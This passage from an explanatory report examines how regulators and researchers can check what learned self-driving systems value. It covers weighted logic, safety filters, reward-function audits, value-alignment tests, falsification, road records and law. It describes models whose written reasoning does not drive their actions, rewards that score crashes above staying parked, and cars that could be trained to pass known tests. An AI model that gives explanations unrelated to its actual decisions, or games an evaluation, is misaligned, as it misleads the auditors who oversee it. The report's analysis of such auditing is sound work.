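Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, removed the products in two steps. The first, pruning, deletes parts of the formula that can't determine a trajectory's score. If the trajectory obeys the whole formula, these are the parts with negative or zero values. For example, if the car must eventually slow to walking pace, the moments when it is still driving faster have negative margins and don't affect the maximum, whatever their weights. If the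 trajectory breaks the formula, pruning deletes the parts with positive or zero values instead.

All the remaining values for a trajectory then have the same sign, so the software can take logarithms of their sizes, which turn products into sums. In the cyclist example, a person who prefers following to crossing has weights that satisfy 0.5 × w₁ < 0.2 × w₂. After taking logarithms, this becomes

log w₁ − log w₂ < log 0.4

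This is linear in the two unknowns, log w₁ and log w₂. Logarithms preserve order, so the ranking doesn't change. For negative scores, the software swaps minimum and maximum, because a larger violation is worse.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here these represent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular part determines a minimum or whether the weights match a particular answer. Given enough time, standard solvers can find the weights that match the most answers and prove that no other weights match more.

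The team tested this on a simulated robot and a Formula 1 race, not on road traffic. The robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a third. Reversing one of the five preferences changed its path, which shows that the method responds to small changes in the data. For the race, the Italian Grand Prix, the team wrote a formula covering starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. The team then fitted the formula's weights to the finishing orders of three races and used them to predict the order in 2025. The table gives the share of pairs of cars that were predicted in the right order.

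| Cars included | Method | Three training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random search | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Mixed-integer program | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random search | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | Mixed-integer program | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The new method fitted the training races better, but its advantage on the 2025 race is unclear. For all cars, the results of random search varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, more than the gap between the methods. When the team left lap times out of the formula, the program still ordered 90.2% of pairs correctly in the training races, but only 64.7% in 2025. Optimal weights can evidently overfit, and they can't make up for a condition missing from the formula.

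The solver also hit a four-hour limit on a 32-core computer, so the team could not guarantee that the Formula 1 weights were optimal. Three races of about 20 cars are a small dataset for driving research.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only how the formula ranks trajectories, not whether the top one is safe. In the cyclist example, neither condition covers oncoming traffic, so a car could cross into the path of a van and still satisfy both. A rule can also be wrong. A limit of 1 m may be adequate at low speed but frightening when a car passes at 80 km/h. Learned weights can't correct either problem, and Karagulle and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their method depends on experts to write the formulas.

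Faulty perception also undermines the guarantee. If the car measures a passing gap as 1.05 m, it counts the pass as obeying the rule even if the true gap is 0.95 m. In the 2024 study, one participant's weights ranked a particular trajectory fourth out of 17. Adding a little random noise to the trajectory made it break the rule, so it dropped to last. Karagulle and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the ranking changes in response to a violation that a smoother score might not reflect. On the road, however, sensor noise could just as easily make an unlawful trajectory look lawful.

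The guarantee also doesn't help when every option breaks a rule. Suppose a van blocks the opposite lane and following would take 30 seconds. Following now breaks the delay condition with a margin of −1, while squeezing past breaks the clearance condition with a margin of −0.3. With equal weights, the scores equal these margins, so squeezing past ranks higher. With the weights of the person who preferred to follow, the scores are −1 and −0.03, so squeezing past leads by even more. A small clearance weight makes clearance decisive when the car can obey every rule, but it also shrinks the penalty for violating clearance.

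No weights in this formula make the car follow in both situations. Following beats crossing on the empty road only if the clearance weight is less than 0.4 times the delay weight, and it beats squeezing past when the van is there only if the clearance weight is more than 3.3 times the delay weight. The original version by Mehdipour and colleagues, whose weights add up to 1, avoids this conflict by multiplying a positive margin by one minus its weight and a negative margin by the weight itself. With weights of 0.9 for clearance and 0.1 for delay, the car follows in both situations.

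A rulebook that ranks clearance above delay would also make the car wait. Alternatively, the developer could loosen the delay limit until no realistic wait exceeds it. The 2024 study similarly included comfort conditions that any reasonable driving meets, to give the formula more weights to learn. But with a limit of ten minutes, waits of 12 and 30 seconds have margins of 0.98 and 0.95, so the formula would barely distinguish them.

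Nobody has shown that the method works for a full set of traffic rules. The driving studies used short formulas for three kinds of situation, whereas Censi and colleagues expected a whole region to need roughly 200 rules. Longer formulas, longer trajectories and more comparisons enlarge the optimisation problem, and someone would also have to check that a car can obey all the rules at once.

### A safety filter after the learned policy

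Developers can also leave the learned policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which monitors the actions the policy proposes and overrides those that threaten to cause harm. In an older design called Simplex, a high-performance controller normally drives, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when safety is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this design as the origin of many later filters for autonomous driving.

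Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a filter for an end-to-end driving policy without retraining it. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on acceleration, braking or steering. If the policy's command exceeds a limit, the filter substitutes the nearest command that respects them all. Several of the limits depend on the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

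v = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

If a pedestrian is 10 m ahead and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 10 m/s, so a car travelling at 12 m/s has to brake.

In simulated hazards unfamiliar to the policy, the filter raised the share of routes completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. But penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts became more common. On familiar hazards, the overall driving score fell from 90.2 to 86.7. The scores without the filter came from a public leaderboard rather than a new run by the same team, so some of these differences could come from the test set-up.

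The filter suits developers who already have a policy, because it needs only the policy's command and its representation of the scene. It is less suited to following passengers' preferences. If the policy commands the car to squeeze past the cyclist, a filter with a clearance rule can brake, but it can't plan a wide pass across the line, even if the passenger would prefer that to waiting. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their filter cannot generate a safe trajectory that the planner never proposed. Weighted logic would rule out squeezing past and then use the learned weights to choose between following the cyclist and crossing the line.

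The five rules also set no minimum passing distance. The obstacle rule checks a corridor around the planned path, but the corridor narrows when the policy steers around an obstacle, so the rule might allow a pass at 0.7 m.

Guan and colleagues expect that practical end-to-end systems will need some runtime check, because most published work on them reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes, however, that outside the conditions a filter was designed for, it keeps intervening but no longer guarantees anything. The paper investigates making the filter stricter when the policy seems less confident, which helps only if low confidence signals danger. A car could combine weighted logic with a filter, but if both relied on the same perception system, neither would protect a cyclist that the system failed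 to detect.

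## Checking what a learned driving system values

Safety rules and filters can stop a car from passing a cyclist too closely, but they leave it many choices. In the invented example, the car can keep its distance and still wait anywhere from five seconds to five minutes before crossing the solid line. What a regulator or other outside checker can learn about those choices depends on what the developer provides, which could be the reward function, a version of the system to query or run in a simulator, or nothing beyond the car's record on the road.

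### Reading the reward function

If a developer trained a policy on a written reward function, a checker can work out what that function favours before the car drives. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple tests for this and reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail and usually had to write to their authors, because only one of the ten fully described its training problem.

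One test checks whether a reward ranks a pair of drives the way almost everyone would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten rewards they examined allowed this comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher. In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, one metre of progress counted 50,000 times as much as the worst possible collision damage. A crash ended the drive, so the car could earn no more reward, but it kept what it had already earned.

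Another test finds the crash rate that a reward would accept in return for progress. Let p be the share of trips that must succeed for driving to score the same as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

For every crash there are then p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so the accepted distance per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

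Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 for a collision, and the trip is 10 km long. A successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability p of completing the trip is about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 100 km. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

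| Collision penalty | Score for crashing halfway | Crash rate the reward accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A certain crash scores higher than staying parked |
| 100 | −95 | One per 100 km |
| 100,000 | −99,995 | One per 100,000 km |

The calculation is worth doing because a crash penalty of 100 looks severe next to a reward of 1 point per kilometre. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

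Designers may choose mild penalties because a large one can teach a policy that drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that a developer can instead start with a competent policy, or raise the penalty to its true value as training proceeds. Post-training starts from a policy that can drive, so this reason for mild penalties is weaker now than it was in 2021.

The problem remains, though, because the same calculation applies to NAVSIM's original score, which many teams use as a training reward. In the cyclist example, following scored 0.83 and overtaking scored 1. An at-fault collision with the cyclist would score 0, so if overtaking carries a collision risk of q, its expected score is 1 − q. A policy that maximised the expected score would overtake whenever the risk was below 17%. NAVSIM's designers presumably never meant to endorse that, but a score that is good enough for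 comparing planners can still be reckless to train on.

Other tests check for rewards that prescribe how to drive instead of measuring the outcome. Knox and colleagues found these in at least 13 of the 19 publications. One reward gave a bonus for each vehicle overtaken, which would encourage a car to pass even if it saved no time. Another penalised lane changes, including those that would give a pedestrian more room. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way partly reflect the quirks of a training algorithm, so a checker shouldn't treat them as anyone's considered view of how much a delay matters.

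Learned rewards are harder to judge than hand-written ones. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, although their tests can catch some errors. A checker can use a neural-network reward as easily as a formula to score a parked car and a crash, but the check covers only the drives the checker thought to try. A policy can also fail to do what its reward favours, so the policy needs testing too.

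### Questioning the system

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest set of questions a tester could use to tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. They call a system aligned if its behaviour is optimal under the tester's reward function.

Suppose the tester holds the original weights from the cyclist example: 5 for clearance, 0.8 for crossing the line and 1 for delay. With a 12-second wait, the tester prefers crossing to following and following to squeezing past. A car that gives the same two answers must have weights that satisfy

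line < 1.2 × delay

1.2 × delay < 0.8 × clearance

Asking the car to choose between crossing and squeezing past would be redundant, because these answers already imply that it prefers crossing. The method removes such questions. It also needs fewer questions than learning the car's weights would, because many different weights lead to the same choices and the tester doesn't need to know which the car has.

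But passing the test shows only that a car chooses correctly in the situations tested. A car with a clearance weight of 1.6 and the tester's other weights would answer both questions correctly. If a van then blocked the opposite lane, that car would squeeze past after 13 seconds, while a car with all the tester's weights would do so only after 40. A better question would be whether to squeeze past or follow for 39 seconds, because a car that accepts a 39-second wait would also accept any shorter one.

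Brown and colleagues tried their method in the driving simulation that Sadigh and colleagues had used to learn preferences. They first generated tests from the answers of a simulated person whose reward they knew. The best tests sorted every candidate correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%, which is encouraging for a first attempt but far too low for licensing a car. The candidates were only sets of reward weights, which are much easier to test than a trained driving network.

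The mathematical guarantee rests on three strong assumptions: the system always chooses what its own reward ranks highest, that reward is a weighted sum of features, and the tester uses the same features. DriveCritic would fail the first, because its choice sometimes depended on the order of the trajectories. Brown and colleagues defend the third by pointing out that a neural network can learn the features and that some robots can detect when one is missing. That may work when one team builds both the robot and the test, but a regulator testing a plain end-to-end network would have no list of features to use.

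A tester who can only watch what the system does cannot get exact proof, because a policy with any randomness might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tested several shortcuts in simple grid worlds. The most accurate one, which used a method for choosing examples that teach a reward efficiently, was nearly always right. Real roads present far more situations than a grid world, and a regulator would have to choose a few of them to watch.

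### Searching for failures

Falsification searches a simulator for scenes in which a system breaks a rule. It needs no access to the system's reward or its internal workings. Chang and colleagues used their ranked rules to test two driving agents this way, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a rule-based planner that followed a given path.

The tests covered 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accidents, which the team reconstructed from collision reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For each scenario, the software tried 30 variations of details such as speeds and braking force, using earlier results to choose variations that were more likely to cause trouble. At about 20 seconds per run, running all the tests on one agent would take around 38 hours on a single machine, which a regulator could easily manage.

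The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule. The average error value, in brackets, ranges from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken), and breaking a higher-ranked rule raises it more.

| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% (0.127) | 96.9% (0.134) |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | 86.4% (0.124) | 97.7% (0.161) |
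| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% (0.470) | 96.5% (0.252) |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% (0.265) | 92.7% (0.105) |

These percentages come from a search for scenarios in which the agent breaks a rule, so they are not failure rates for normal driving. The rules also cover comfort and staying near the centre of the lane, so a run in which the agent drifts slightly counts the same as one in which it hits a pedestrian. People did not drive the same scenarios, so it's unclear how often a good human driver would break a rule in them.

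The error values are more useful than the frequency of violations. In near-accidents involving only vehicles, both agents broke a rule almost every time, but the planner's average error value was nearly twice the trained policy's. The planner therefore tended to break more rules, or more important ones.

Even a serious violation shows a bad priority only if the car had a better option. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car in Austin that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. The swerve would be a counterexample because the car left its lane, although almost everyone would want the car to swerve. In one of the simulated scenarios, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the agent's path. The agent hit the vehicle in one run and avoided it in another by swerving out of the drivable area. Both runs count as failures, but the swerve is clearly better than the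 collision.

To learn what a driving system values, a checker should compare each failure with the best trajectory available at that moment. If the car swerved off the road when it could have braked safely in its lane, something is wrong with its priorities or its perception. The published rates don't separate avoidable violations from unavoidable ones.

### Explanations that match the action

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning as they drive, which would seem to make them much easier to check. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) promotes the company's Alpamayo 1.5 model partly by claiming that its explanations improve safety auditing.

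An explanation is no help if it contradicts what the car does, so some developers train models to act consistently with their stated reasoning. Yang and colleagues list consistency between reasoning and action among the rewards used in post-training, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning matches its action.

An explanation can match a car's action without being the reason for it. Suppose the car waits behind a cyclist and its model outputs the explanation that a van is approaching. The model is rewarded because the explanation fits the action. But the car may be waiting because it learned from an older planner that hardly ever crossed solid lines, in which case it would have waited even with no oncoming traffic. Rewarding consistency doesn't rule this out, because a model can improve its score by changing the explanation to suit the action.

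To find what caused an action, a checker has to change a possible cause and see whether the action changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes two ways to do this, which are altering the written reasoning and editing the images to remove an object that the reasoning mentions. For example, if the reasoning says the car is waiting for a van, but the car still waits when the van is removed, the van was not the reason.

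In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers replaced the reasoning of two models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, with contradictory instructions, such as to brake hard, turn or accelerate. The planned trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of its own recent movement. The reasoning had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any version of the test. It had a small effect on OpenREAD, but only after the researchers removed the images. The study concludes that these models produce their reasoning alongside the trajectory and don't use it to plan.

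That seriously weakens NVIDIA's claim about auditing. It is also hard to reconcile with the work of Seo and Joa, who slightly improved Alpamayo 1.5's plans by adjusting how strongly its reasoning influenced them. Their controller may have amplified an influence that is normally too weak to matter.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. When people evaluated a leading model's reasoning, better reasoning did not consistently accompany better trajectories. Gammelli and Pavone's training method improved their measure of faithfulness by 18% over training on trajectory error, but by only 4% over existing methods for aligning reasoning with action.

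### Explanations built into the decision

A more promising approach is to make the decision depend on the explanation. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), from MIT and Motional, did this with CW-Net in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Nature published the work in September 2026. The team replaced a planner's trajectory scorer with one whose only inputs are named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The planner's choice therefore has to be based on the concepts that appear on the display.

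*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a real test car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. According to the display, the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In the other case, the car reliably stopped when it came near a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. An observer could have wrongly concluded from the car's behaviour that the planner had learned to protect cyclists.

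CW-Net can name only the concepts the team trained it to detect, and it can be wrong about them. A wrong concept can still explain a stop correctly, as the imaginary vehicle did. But the display shows only which concepts are active, not how many seconds of delay the planner would accept to give a cyclist more room.

In online simulation studies, Kenny and colleagues found that participants predicted the car's behaviour better when they saw the concepts offered as explanations. The team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so the method has yet to be shown to work on the systems that companies now deploy.

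### What the road record shows

Crash statistics can be used to check a driving system without access to its software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Although Waymo did the analysis itself, this is strong evidence that its cars seldom get into crashes that hurt people.

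A fleet's crash rate is very little evidence of how its cars trade off courtesy, legality and delay. The rate could be low because the cars wait behind every cyclist, or because they pass closely but react fast enough to avoid a collision. Injury statistics do not include frightened cyclists, illegal line crossings or delays to other drivers.

Those statistics can miss driving that regulators consider dangerous, as California's freeway order shows. *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them starting November 11. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents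 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its crash rate.

Seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area construction zones in May. Walford recounts that, in its June recall filing, the company said the software had either failed to recognise the zones or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Fixing the first fault requires better perception, while fixing the second requires changing the software's priorities. Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July, but similar incidents followed in November.

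The filing is a rare public description of a trade-off in a commercial self-driving system, and it appeared only after the cars had driven between the cones. The DMV's restriction will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo must show that its cars behave better, but it might do so without publishing what its software prioritises over staying out of a closed lane.

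### What the law requires

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car must be able to travel "safely and legally". The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". A car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, which leaves an unspecified amount of room for trade-offs between the law and other goals. In the cyclist example, this standard would probably rule out squeezing past, since the Highway Code advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 m, but it doesn't specify how long the car should wait before crossing the line.

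UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the system to follow local traffic rules and not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver, with a set reaction time and braking strength, for judging which collisions a car could have prevented. This model is useful for assessing emergency braking but doesn't cover courtesy. The UN has since developed a broader regulation for automated driving based on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe.

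The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, comes closest to regulating values. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or give people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside. These provisions rule out sparing the young over the old, which Moral Machine users favoured, and cars that put their occupants first, which participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' studies wanted for themselves. They do not cover everyday trade-offs between clearance and time.

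The British Act, Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation give authorities ways to obtain safety information from manufacturers, but none specifically requires a manufacturer to disclose the trade-offs its software has learned. An official could ask about these trade-offs, but would first have to know which ones matter.

A manufacturer could disclose its system's driving preferences by reporting how its car behaves in a set of simulated scenes, including how long it waits behind a cyclist before crossing a solid line and how much room it leaves when a van is coming. It wouldn't have to publish the network's parameters, which would be of little use to a regulator. It could repeat the report after every software update. The regulator would need to keep some of the scenes secret, or manufacturers could train their cars to pass the test.
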